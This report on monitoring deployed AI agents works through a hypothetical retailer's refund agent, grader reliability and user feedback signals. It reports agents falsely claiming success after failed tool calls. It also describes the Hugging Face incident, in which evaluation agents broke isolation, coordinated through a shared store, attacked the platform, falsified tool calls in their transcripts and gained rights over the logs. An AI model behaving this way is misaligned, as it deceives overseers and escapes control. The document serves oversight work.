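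| Tool | How it links an effect to the agent | Measured slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| *AgentSight* | Descent, timing and matching text | 0.4–4.9% |
| AgentLoupe, by Bao and colleagues | Labels on programs, files and network connections | 4.5–8.0% |
| Agent-Warden, by Cui and colleagues | Labels on programs and files | 0.2–3.5% |
| ExecWeave, by Wong and Chen | A single matching program | 62–409% |

These slowdowns are not directly comparable. AgentSight and AgentLoupe were tested with a real agent, which spends much of its time waiting for the model, so the slowdown from any monitoring looks small. Agent-Warden and ExecWeave were tested on rapid bursts of file and program activity with no model involved. Agent-Warden's low figures are therefore more impressive, although it records fewer kinds of event than AgentSight.

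### A refund missing from the ledger

Suppose the retailer runs a separate trial of an agent that can issue refunds of up to $25 itself, instead of only proposing them. A customer reports a chipped $20 bowl. The agent calls the payment service, but the call times out. The agent then writes, "We have refunded $20 to your card," although the payment ledger contains no such refund.

*HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark of risky agent behaviour, calls it a "state false report" when a tool returns a failure or an unknown outcome and the agent reports success. Its rules require judging the action and the later report separately. In this case, the agent was right to call the payment service, but its message to the customer was a mistake.

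Other system-layer records can narrow down what happened to the money. If the network log records no connection to the payment service, the request never left the machine. If the payment service received the request and rejected it, its log should contain the reason. If it accepted the request, the ledger may be slow to update.

A program can make the comparison automatically. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) defines success as a condition on the state of the world after the action. For a refund, adapted from its example of an invoice, the condition would be:

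C = [a ledger entry exists] ∧ [its order number matches] ∧ [its amount matches]

C equals 1 only if all three parts are true. A program that checks only whether an entry exists would accept a refund of $2 instead of $20. A check that runs before the ledger updates will report a good refund as missing. The retailer would also want to require exactly one entry, to catch double payments.

Suppose the trial covers 1,000 refunds, with these results:

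| | Refund in ledger | No refund in ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reports success | 940 | 30 |
| Agent reports failure | 10 | 20 |

Thirty customers are expecting refunds they won't receive. In ten other cases, the refund went through even though the agent reported that it had failed, perhaps because the payment service replied too late. Staff who trust the agent's report may refund those customers twice.

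The rate of false success depends on the denominator. The agent's 30 false claims of success are 3.1% of its 970 success claims, but 60% of the 50 refunds missing from the ledger. Advani's rates for customer-service agents are also shares of failed runs, so they are comparable to the 60%. Advani also tested coding agents on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps. The agents that explicitly signal when they are done claimed success in 75.8% of their failed runs.

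An agent can unintentionally make a false report even after checking its work. *Incident-Arena* (2026), which tests agents on repairing computer systems, included a database fault that came back about once a second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported that it had fixed the fault after running a test that happened to succeed just before the fault returned. On the normal version of the task, all 17 reports were correct. The agent's own check is therefore not enough, and the operator should check again later.

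Checking only the final state can also miss a false report. *EnvOpt* (2026) describes two runs in which a tool refused to deliver some audio clips. One agent admitted the problem, while the other claimed to have delivered them. Both later got permission and completed the delivery, so the automatic check gave both full marks. The retailer could miss a false claim in the same way if it compared the ledger with the agent's claims only at the end of the day. To catch a claim that was false when the customer read it, the retailer needs to compare the times of the message and the ledger entry.

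The refund may be wrong even if the two accounts agree. For example, if a staff member had approved the $60 proposal in the original bowl task, the ledger would have matched it exactly.

### Reconstructing the Hugging Face incident

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) shows how much investigators can learn by combining an agent's transcript with records from the systems it used. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. Two staff members from METR, an independent evaluator, and one from Redwood Research, a research group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour.

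The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, each with the actions and reasoning of one agent. They also had 1.2 million entries from a shared software store that the agents had turned into a message board. Most entries were fragments of files. Once reassembled, they came to about 6,000 files and 63,000 messages. The investigators traced messages to the agents that wrote and read them and found that about 1,200 agents had communicated and about 700 had gone on to join the attack. They needed the shared store to see this scale, because a single transcript could show only that one agent had found others.

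They also tested how complete their records were by picking 100 messages at random and searching the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. From this they concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. However, many transcripts had gaps, so the transcripts contained only a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The retailer could use the same method by picking 100 refunds from its ledger and looking for the matching step in the agent's traces.

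The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions and gave only approximate start and end times for each run. METR had to estimate the action times, and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Recording the time of every action from the start would have avoided this work.

More seriously, over 7% of the transcripts contained falsified tool calls, where the agent appeared to run one command but actually ran another. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones. METR thought tampering with the message board was unlikely, but it couldn't be certain because agents had gained administrator rights over the store before OpenAI copied it. A log is independent only if the agent can't change it, so the operator should keep it on a separate system that the agent can't access.

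A system-layer signal also helped OpenAI discover its own role in the Hugging Face attack. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), an internal monitoring tool raised an alert on July 19 about unusual identity-related API calls. The next day, the company found evidence that its own agents were responsible for the attack, which had peaked between July 11 and 13. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes how the company reconstructed the agents' activity and asked outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings.

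### Purpose, volume and hosted agents

Low-level events don't show the purpose of an action. A system log may show that the retailer's agent read order 4417, but not that the customer was asking about order 4471. A read of either order would look normal. Timing can also mislead an engineer who checks only the events just before a failure, because the cause may be much earlier. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) gives the example of an outdated memory record at step 3 that causes a failure at step 18.

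The volume of data is a practical problem. If each of the retailer's tasks produced 500 system events, about as many as AgentSight captured in its first case, the retailer would collect five million a week. *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (2026) found that tools which trace a large set of system calls produce huge logs and lose a considerable part of them, so an event's absence from the log is only weak evidence that it didn't happen. Recording fewer kinds of event helps, but the operator has to decide in advance which ones matter.

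People can't read this much data either. METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts, using about $400,000 worth of computing credits provided by OpenAI. The agents made mistakes, and one missed a large amount of data while preparing an early chart. METR believed it could not have done the work in the available time without the agents.

Operators often have no access to the machine. If the retailer rents its model, it can observe the requests that leave its own servers, but it can't observe the provider's servers. Wong and Chen point out that the same is true of a tool that runs on someone else's computer. If a vendor hosts the whole agent, the retailer can't attach eBPF probes to anything. Rao and colleagues cite earlier work which found that developers, hosts and providers each have only part of the information.

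The retailer would still control its order database and payment ledger. It can give the agent a separate account on each, instead of letting the agent share one with the staff. The audit logs will then show which changes came from the agent, whoever hosts it.

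## Application-layer signals

Application-layer signals show whether the task achieved its purpose. At the retailer, that means the customer gets an accurate answer and any money due. Recording this is much harder than recording that a task finished. For example, a coding agent's build may finish, but Wang and colleagues point out that the resulting program can still contain bugs.

### Comparing the refund with the amount due

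For a refund task, the retailer could define success as:

S = [the payment goes to the customer who placed the order] ∧ [its amount equals the amount due] ∧ [there is exactly one payment]

The amount due is the hard part because it has to come from a different source than the agent used. In the bowl task, a program that takes the price from the faulty order service will get $60 and approve the refund. The invoice from the day of purchase, issued before the fault, shows $20.

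The retailer should check both the agent's proposal and the final payment, because checking only payments gives the agent credit for the staff's corrections. If a staff member changes the agent's proposed 60 to 20 before sending, the payment is correct, but the task still counts as a failure.

Suppose a program can calculate the amount due in 2,000 of the 10,000 weekly tasks, such as when a parcel never arrived. In the others, either someone has to judge how badly a vase is scratched, or the email asks a question that doesn't involve payment.

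Simple rules cover more tasks, because each one only has to exclude some bad results. For example, a refund should not exceed the order total, and the order number in the reply should belong to the customer who wrote in. Passing such a rule is weak evidence of success, since the $60 refund also stays within the order total. Failing one doesn't prove that the result is wrong, either. In *AgentRewardBench* (2025), experts labelled over 1,300 runs by web agents, and the benchmarks' rule-based checks rejected many runs that the experts accepted. At the retailer, a rule that caps refunds at the item's price would flag a refund that correctly includes return postage.

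A final-state check also ignores how the agent reached that state, as *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) points out about tests of computer-use agents. The experts in *AgentRewardBench* therefore marked unintended side effects separately from success. If the retailer's agent proposes the right refund but quotes another customer's address in the same reply, the task still counts as a success under S.

### Handovers, abandonment and late corrections

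Other outcome signals come from ordinary business operations. The delays below are rough guesses for a company like the retailer. A ticket is the support system's record of one request.

| Signal | Usual delay | Common false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| State check | Seconds for a proposal, a day for a payment | The ledger has not updated yet |
| Rule check | Seconds | A valid exception, such as refunded postage |
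| Handover to a person | Minutes | The agent rightly passes on a legal threat |
| Abandonment | Days | The customer has the answer and sees no need to reply |
| Reopened ticket | Days to weeks | The customer writes back to say thank you |
| Reversed refund | Days to months | The customer's card has expired |
| Reverted code (for a coding agent) | Hours to months | The company drops a feature that worked |

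A handover here means that the agent passes an email to staff without drafting a reply. A lower handover rate saves work, but it may also lead to more failures. Suppose new instructions reduce the rate from 10% to 4%. The agent now drafts replies to 600 more emails a week, which are probably some of the hardest. If it fails on 30% of them, the retailer has 180 more failures a week, even though the handover rate on its dashboard has improved.

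Late signals are often the most trustworthy, but they can arrive too late to be much use. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes a team that runs an insurance agent and learns about its errors only through consequences such as financial losses or delayed approvals for patients. Rao and colleagues cite research that found correct labels for deployed systems are often delayed, costly or unavailable.

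Delay also distorts comparisons. Suppose 5% of the retailer's tickets eventually reopen, but only 2% do so within a week of the reply. If the retailer compares week-old tickets with last spring's, which have had time to reach 5%, the reopening rate will falsely appear to have improved. The retailer can avoid this mistake by comparing tickets at the same age, for example by counting only those that reopen within seven days of the reply.

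Reopened tickets also reveal some errors much more often than others. A customer who receives too little will probably write back, while one who receives too much probably won't. If the agent becomes too generous, the reopening rate may therefore fall.

### Twice the code, no rise in the share reverted

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its engineers' output with AI. The company measured output in merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that have become part of the product, usually after colleagues review them. A revert is a pull request that undoes an earlier change.

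The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, while the share that were reverts fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change was in place, its author was no more likely to start a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature.

This is good evidence against a sudden drop in quality. If much of the extra code had been badly broken, engineers would have had to undo it. The developers also don't seem to have inflated the count by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines.

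The revert share is less informative about slow or subtle damage. By the study's estimates, reverts per developer increased by a factor of 1.4, but all pull requests increased by a factor of 1.8. Growth can also lower the share without any change in quality, because reverts come later than the changes they undo. Suppose engineers revert 5% of changes a month after merging them. If they merge 1,000 changes one month and make 2,000 pull requests the next, 50 of those 2,000 are reverts, a share of 2.5%. The company's output grew more gradually, so this effect was probably much smaller there.

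People also have to notice a fault before they revert it, and they were reviewing less. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. He et al. warn that their short-term measures miss defects, incidents and maintainability. For example, engineers might spend years working around a clumsy piece of code without reverting it.

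### When closing tickets becomes the goal

He and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Rao and colleagues report that attendees at the NIST workshops also named the law as a major challenge for monitoring.

Suppose the retailer's target is the share of tickets closed within a day. At first, staff keep a ticket open until they have solved the problem or the customer stops replying. Then a manager changes the software so that each ticket closes as soon as a reply goes out. The agent's drafts stay the same. Of 10,000 customers, 2,000 need more than one reply because the first asked for a photo or got something wrong.

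| | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets opened | 10,000 | 11,200 |
| Tickets closed within a day | 8,000 (80%) | 11,200 (100%) |
| Customers who open a second ticket | 0 | 1,200 |
| Customers whose problem the retailer solves | 9,400 (94%) | 9,200 (92%) |

Under the new rule, 1,200 of those 2,000 customers open a second ticket and get help, and 800 give up. The closure rate is now perfect and the team appears to handle 12% more work, but fewer customers get what they need.

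The retailer could instead count all tickets from one customer about the same order within 30 days as one problem. This would catch the 1,200 repeat tickets, but not the 800 customers who gave up. To find those customers, someone has to examine a random sample of closed tickets.

### Automated graders and their rubrics

An automated grader is a program or language model that scores an agent's output or trace. Operators use language models as graders mostly for tasks that a simple program can't check.

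A grader can judge a run only from the evidence it is given. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu et al., 2026) tested six grading methods on 931 runs by agents that operate Android phones. A simple grader given up to 48 screenshots from a run was 2 to 7 percentage points more accurate than one given only the last screenshot. More elaborate methods, such as splitting the task into subgoals first, were not consistently better. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that call tools, the grader receives the criteria for completing the task and a list of database changes.

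The retailer's grader would need the customer's email, the draft, the proposed amount, the refund policy and the invoice. If it read the agent's trace instead of the invoice, it would find $60 in the lookup result and probably approve the refund.

The grader also needs a rubric, a written list of criteria. "Is this reply accurate and helpful?" is a poor criterion, because two careful reviewers could easily answer it differently. The retailer might use these:

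- Does the proposed refund equal the invoice price of the damaged or missing items, plus any postage that the policy allows?
- Does the policy allow everything the draft promises?
- Does every factual statement in the draft appear in the email, the order record or the policy?
- Does the draft answer each of the customer's questions?

The grader answers yes, no or "can't tell" and quotes the evidence for each answer. Any "no" fails the draft, and "can't tell" sends it to a person. The human annotators in *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) had a similar third option, "ambiguous".

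The rubric should also say how to grade lucky guesses. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a test of graders for computer-use agents, counts a correct answer as a failure if the agent neither obtained nor verified it through the computer. *EVIDENT* (2026) labels true successes separately from those without proper support. The retailer's definition of failure concerns only the result, so a correct guess would pass. It should still have its own label, because the next guess may be wrong.

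### Checking a grader against people

*Skill Coverage* (2026) describes a sensible procedure. Two people independently label the same sample to test whether the rubric gives consistent results. The grader then labels that sample too. The researchers compare the results before they freeze the grader's instructions and use the grader on the rest of the data.

In *MM-ToolSandBox*, the annotators saw the same information as the grader, but not its verdicts. This is a fair test of the grader's judgement, but an operator also needs to know whether the information was right. If the retailer's reviewers saw only the $60 lookup result, they would agree with the grader, and both would be wrong. At least some reviewers should be free to open the invoice and anything else they want.

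The table compares graders with people on several recent sets of agent runs, including two more phone benchmarks, *iPrefBench* (2026) and *iOSWorld* (2026). The hard cases from Sun and colleagues are mostly runs on which their annotators initially disagreed.

| Source | Runs | Agreement with human labels | Cohen's κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| *iPrefBench* | 100 | 97.0% | 0.94 |
| *EVIDENT*, four outcome labels | 126 | 88.1–92.1% | 0.82–0.87 |
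| *iOSWorld* | 128 | 89% | 0.77 |
| Wang, Gu and colleagues | 931 | 76.4–90.9% | Not given |
| Sun and colleagues, hard cases | 284 | Mean 52%, best below 70% | Not given |

People also disagree sometimes: in the study by Wang, Gu and colleagues, pairs of annotators agreed 88.4% of the time before discussing their differences. The graders in that study included Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and those in *OSReward* included the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Newer models would probably do better in both studies.

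Cohen's κ (kappa) corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if the grader and the people gave their verdicts at random but in the same proportions as before. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

The correction matters at the retailer because failures are rare. A useless grader that passes every draft agrees with a perfect reviewer 92% of the time, but its κ is 0. Suppose a better grader is right about 90% of the good drafts and 90% of the bad ones. In a week, it flags 720 of the 800 failures, but also 920 of the 9,200 good drafts. More than half of its 1,640 flags are wrong, and the failure rate appears to be 16.4% instead of 8%. An operator who knows how often the grader makes each kind of mistake can correct the count. The grader's κ is 0.54, but it would be 0.80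 on a sample with equal numbers of successes and failures.

Benchmark figures therefore don't transfer directly. Failures made up 47% of the runs in the study by Wang, Gu and colleagues and 57% in the full set from Sun and colleagues. Sample sizes don't transfer either, because a random 100 of the retailer's drafts would contain only about eight failures. The grader's measured catch rate would be 88% if it missed one of them and 63% if it missed three. About 1,000 drafts would give the retailer some 80 failures to test the grader on, and would take about 83 hours to review.

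### Known biases

The most worrying grader bias for an operator is leniency towards an agent that says it succeeded. Sun and colleagues tested 27 models as graders on 1,019 runs. The graders often accepted failed runs when the agent declared the task complete, while the opposite mistake was much less common. They relied more on the agent's narrative than on what the screen showed.

A grader may lose little accuracy if it doesn't see the agent's narrative. The simple grader in the study by Wang, Gu and colleagues reached up to 90.9% accuracy without reading the agent's reasoning. The retailer could test its own grader on 50 drafts it knows are bad, with and without the agent's confident closing note. If the grader passes more of them with the note, the retailer should remove it.

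Wang, Gu and colleagues also list three biases from earlier research:

- Position bias: when comparing two answers, the grader favours one because of where it appears.
- Verbosity bias: the grader favours longer answers.
- Self-preference: the grader favours its own model's work.

Swapping the order of the answers or adding polite filler to a draft tests for the first two biases. Self-preference is harder to measure. *iOSWorld* checked 32 runs by an agent whose model came from the same provider as the grader. A grader from another provider agreed with people slightly better, but 32 runs are too few to establish self-preference.

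Grader models also differ in strictness. Wang, Gu and colleagues examined the hardest cases for two models and found that one mostly rejected good runs while the other mostly accepted bad ones. If the retailer switches its grader's model, the measured failure rate could jump even though the agent hasn't changed. The retailer should run both versions of the grader on the same human-labelled drafts before switching.

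### Attaching a grade to a trace

The event `gen_ai.evaluation.result`, defined in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events*, gives operators a standard way to store a grade. For the bowl task, it might look like this:

```
gen_ai.evaluation.name          RefundAmount
gen_ai.evaluation.score.value   0
gen_ai.evaluation.score.label   fail
gen_ai.evaluation.explanation   Invoice shows $20; draft proposes $60
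Parent span                     invoke_agent refund-helper
```

Only the name is always required. The event should be a child of the span that the grader assessed, where possible. If the span's ID isn't available, the event can include the ID of the model's response instead.

The event stores only a grade, so a careless grader and a careful one can write identical records. The convention has no dedicated field for the grader's model or rubric version, so the retailer should add both. It should also fill in the label, because OpenTelemetry notes that a score of 1 can mean "relevant" in one system and "not relevant" in another.

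### What operators do in practice

Between April and November 2025, Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams that had built agents and surveyed 306 practitioners. Of the survey responses, 86 concerned systems in production or pilot use. Only 31 of those answered the question about evaluation methods, and they could choose more than one:

| Method | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Human review | 23 (74%) |
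| Grading by a language model | 16 (52%) |
| Rule-based checks | 13 (42%) |

With so few answers, the 74% would have a margin of error of about 15 points either way even if the respondents were a random sample. They weren't, since many came from the researchers' own networks and events. According to the paper's abstract, 74% "depend primarily on human evaluation", but respondents could choose more than one answer, so the result shows only that they use it.

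Every interviewed team that used a language model as a grader also used human review. In two cases, the grader gave each response a confidence score, and experts reviewed the low-confidence responses and a random sample of the others. The random sample is essential because it can reveal where the grader was confident but wrong. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no fixed set of test tasks with expected answers, and relied instead on user feedback, monitoring and testing versions against each other with live users.

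Human review may have become less thorough since then, at least for software. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. About 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use received a formal review from another person, and the rate for those with AI use was typically about 8 percentage points lower. Between early 2024 and June 2026, the number of comments human reviewers wrote per line of code fell by 64% for pull requests with AI use and by 54% for the others. Longer pull requests could explain part of that fall. A survey that counts "human review" as one method doesn't separate careful reading from quick approval.

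## User ratings, complaints and interruptions

People who work with an agent notice mistakes that no program checks for, and software can record some of their reactions. Explicit feedback is a judgement that users volunteer or give on request, such as a rating or a complaint. Implicit feedback is a judgement that the operator infers from what users do, such as repeating a request or stopping the agent. Edits are also implicit feedback, and the next section covers them.

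### What to record

Suppose the retailer puts thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside each draft, and adds a chat box in which staff can ask the agent for changes. It could then collect these signals:

| Signal | What to record | Causes other than a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Score, reason, and whether the software asked for it | Dislike of the refund policy, a slow draft, a misclick |
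| Complaint | Text, order number, the reply it concerns | A late courier, a faulty product |
| Rephrased request | Both messages and the time between them | A vague first request, a change of mind |
| Verbal correction | The message and the agent's work just before it | The user's own mistake, a matter of taste |
| Interruption | Time, the step in progress, what the user did next | A slow agent, a user who already has enough |
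| Refused permission | Tool, arguments, who or what refused, time taken | An unclear prompt, an automatic rule |
| Abandoned session | Last event, whether the user opened the result | A phone call, a question already answered |

Each record also needs the task's identifier and the version of the draft that the user saw. Otherwise a thumbs-down for the first draft may be attached to the corrected second one.

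Chat messages are the hardest of these to classify. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), a project to simulate users of coding agents, gives a language model sensible rules for doing so. A message is a correction if the person indicates that the agent got something wrong and wants it fixed, or questions a choice the agent made. It isn't a correction if the person gives the next step, answers the agent's question or adds information the agent could not have had. The model has to consider what the agent had just done as well as the message's tone. By these rules, "Isn't the bowl only $20?" is a correction, however polite, while "The customer just phoned and wants a replacement instead" is new information.

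The rules need the text of users' messages. Claude Code doesn't log that text by default, and without it, "thanks" and "that's the wrong order" look much the same. According to Anthropic, turning on logging of users' messages also logs the agent's responses, unless a separate setting excludes them.

Even with the text, a model may report corrections that nobody made. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4 to search 20,574 real coding sessions for breakdowns that developers had objected to, and it returned 29,896. They inspected 100 of these and found that the model's output sometimes criticized work the developer had not objected to, and sometimes attributed faults to the agent that the log could not show. They then added a second pass that checked each reported breakdown against the evidence and removed 46% of them. Two experts reviewed 200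 of the remaining cases and judged 93% to be genuine.

### Selective response

Suppose the retailer's staff rate 5% of failures and 1% of successes, and every rating is accurate. The 800 failures produce 40 thumbs-down and the 9,200 successes produce 92 thumbs-up. Of the 132 ratings that week, 30% are negative, although only 8% of the tasks failed.

In general, if f is the failure rate, and users rate a share a of failures and b of successes, then:

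Negative share of ratings = f·a ÷ (f·a + (1 − f)·b)

Collecting more ratings doesn't correct the error if the proportions stay the same. With ten times as many ratings, the retailer would get 400 thumbs-down and 920 thumbs-up, and would be more confident in the same wrong figure.

The operator sees the 40 and the 92, but not a or b. Those two counts fit very different failure rates:

| Chance of rating a failure, compared with a success | Implied failure rate |
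|---|---|
| Equal | 30.3% |
| 2 times as high | 17.9% |
| 5 times as high | 8.0% |
| 10 times as high | 4.2% |

Trends in ratings can be just as misleading. If a new screen layout makes staff twice as likely to rate a success, the thumbs-up double to 184 and the negative share falls from 30% to 18%, even though the agent hasn't changed.

Statisticians call such ratings "missing not at random", because whether a user leaves one depends on the quality it is supposed to measure. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, start from the common remedy of grouping tasks by topic and weighting each group by its true share of all tasks. This works if, within a topic, good and bad results are equally likely to be rated.

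Suppose that 2,000 of the retailer's 10,000 tasks that week concern damaged goods and 20% of them fail, while 5% of the other 8,000 fail. If staff rate 4% of the damaged-goods tasks and 1% of the others, regardless of whether the task succeeded, 12.5% of the ratings are negative. Weighting each topic's negative share by its share of tasks gives 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 5% = 8%, the true failure rate. But if staff instead rate 5% of failures and 1% of successes in both topics, the weighted figure is 28%, only slightly closer to the true rate than the raw 30%.

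Morandi and Viswanathan therefore also model how likely people are to rate good and bad results. They tested this on a public dataset, with GPT-4's scores as the true quality and simulated users who chose what to rate. The plain average of the ratings missed the true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points. Models with only vague assumptions about response rates missed by 22 to 33 points. With rough prior knowledge of those rates, the error fell to between 4 and 13 points.

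That is a big improvement, but an error of four points is still half the retailer's failure rate. The source of the prior knowledge is also unclear. The paper suggests that operators can get it from the feedback itself, using how often thumbs-up arrive and how far thumbs-down outnumber them. But an operator couldn't tell from the retailer's 40 thumbs-up and 92 thumbs-down that staff are five times as likely to rate a failure as a success, and the table above shows how much the estimate depends on that.

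A simpler approach is for the software to pick 500 drafts a week at random and require staff to rate each one before sending it. About 40 of the 500 would be failures. Some staff would press thumbs-up just to get past the question, so some ratings would be wrong, but the sample would not depend on who chose to complain.

### Failures that draw no reaction

In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) analysed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. In 79% of the failures, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. Potts and Sudhof then replaced the logged 2024 answers with answers from three newer models. The failure rate dropped substantially, but the vast majority of the remaining failures were still silent.

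Users are also more likely to stay silent about some kinds of failure than others. Tang and colleagues could count a breakdown only if the developer objected in the conversation. Developers tend to object when an agent ignores an instruction, but often fix a small coding error themselves without mentioning it. A chart of complaints by type may therefore put the wrong problem at the top. At the retailer, staff might complain about drafts that ignore the house style but correct wrong refund amounts without reporting them.

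The opposite mistake is to treat a missing positive signal as a negative one. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) gives the example of a satisfied user who doesn't copy the model's response. Abandonment is also ambiguous, since a staff member who closes a draft may have found it useless or just stepped away. The retailer can partly separate these cases by checking whether the same person soon sent the customer a reply written from scratch.

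Users seldom confirm that a problem is solved. In 91% of the breakdowns that Tang and colleagues studied, the conversation didn't show whether anyone had resolved it.

### Learning from what users write

A written complaint contains much more information than a thumbs-down, so researchers have tried to train models on complaints. For *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) used conversations from WildChat and from LMSYS, whose users mostly came to compare chatbots. They read 109 conversations and labelled each user message after the first as positive feedback, no feedback, or one of four kinds of negative feedback: a rephrased request, a complaint, a complaint with a correction, or a request for something missing.

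Feedback appeared in 30 of 34 second messages in WildChat and 43 of 74 in LMSYS, and in nearly every message from the fifth onwards. Most of it was negative. But these rates depend on a broad definition of feedback, under which "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" counts as negative. The LMSYS conversations also came from an earlier study that had picked out examples of feedback, so they probably contain more of it than usual.

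Liu and colleagues found several reasons to be careful with this material:

- Detection was poor. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, found only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of its detections were wrong. Current models would probably do better.
- Praise sometimes rewarded bad behaviour. Some users praised the model for complying with a harmful request, to encourage it to continue.
- Training on the complaints had mixed results.

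For the training experiment, the researchers took conversations in which users had complained and had GPT-4o-mini write better answers, once from the original request alone and once with the complaint as well. They then trained two small models on each set of answers. One of them, Mistral-7B trained on WildChat, scored 5.8 on a test of short questions when trained on the answers written without the complaints and 6.3 when trained on those written with them. On a test of longer and more detailed requests, its score fell from 51.7 to 31.8. One possible reason is that a model trained to guess unstated wishes follows stated ones less closely.

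*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion. Models revised flawed answers with and without the user's feedback in 1,000 cases from real conversations. Feedback raised the share of problems solved from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one.

They suspect that earlier studies undervalued feedback because automated graders missed the improvement. To test this, they took real cases where the revision made with feedback solved the problem and the one made without it did not, and had Gemini 3.1 Pro choose between the two. It picked the successful revision in only 34% of the large model's cases and 54% of the small model's. The graders seemed to favour changes in style over substance. Liu and colleagues also relied on automated graders, which could explain part of their disappointing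 result.

It probably doesn't explain all of it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested revising individual answers and did no training. Before the test, they also removed feedback that wouldn't apply to everyone who asked the same question, such as a request for a pasta recipe followed by a demand that it be vegan. This left only 48% of the feedback. They used a model to judge whether each revision had solved the problem. Its judgments agreed well with human ones on artificial errors (κ = 0.81) but poorly on the real conversations (κ = 0.24), so the rise from 70% to 89% is a rough estimate.

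The two papers are easier to reconcile if a complaint is good evidence about the answer it refers to but weaker evidence about what other people want. The evidence about the answer matters more for monitoring. For example, a staff member who writes "the bowl was $20" has identified the fault for the engineer in one line.

The retailer should therefore ask for a reason with each thumbs-down. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also planted errors in good answers and tested feedback of different strengths. Explaining how to fix the error raised the small model's success rate by 32 points, while saying only that something was wrong raised it by 10. The retailer should also be wary of letting an automated grader dismiss complaints, since the grader may be unable to judge the cases where complaints are most needed. Someone should read at least a sample of the complaints it rejects.

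### Interruptions and pushback

The best evidence on interruptions comes from coding agents, whose users can watch them work. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, and in 45.7% they corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure after it had finished.

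A user's objection does not necessarily mean that the task failed. A language model that read the whole sessions gave 87.5% of them at least 50 out of 100 for success, whereas counting every objection as a failed task would suggest that these agents hardly worked. Many developers evidently correct the agent several times before accepting a result. The developers were early adopters who chose to share their work, so other users may behave differently.

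The count also depends heavily on the definition. Tang and colleagues, whose data included 5,785 sessions from an earlier release of *SWE-chat*, found only about five breakdowns per hundred user messages with command-line agents. They required clear evidence for each breakdown and counted a problem that ran over several messages as one episode. If the retailer keeps one definition, it can compare its own rate from month to month, but it would learn very little by comparing that rate with a published figure.

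Users' habits also change with experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people who had used Claude Code for about 10 sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted it in around 9%. If a company's developers all gained experience at the same time, its interruption rate might nearly double even if the agent stayed the same. Comparing users with similar experience would avoid this.

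Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by their apparent reason. The most common were:

| Reason for interrupting | Share |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step personally | 7% |
| The requirements had changed | 5% |

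Only the first two clearly suggest a problem, and even the first includes facts that the agent could not have known. The user's next action helps distinguish them. Someone who stops the agent and types a correction has probably seen an error, but a user who commits the code after stopping it may be happy with the work.

A fall in interruptions is just as ambiguous, since the agent may be working better or users may have stopped watching it. Among Anthropic's staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

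### Approvals given out of habit

Before an agent takes a sensitive action, the software may ask the user for permission. An approval is weak evidence of the user's confidence, because people approve almost all of these requests. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts, although they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents.

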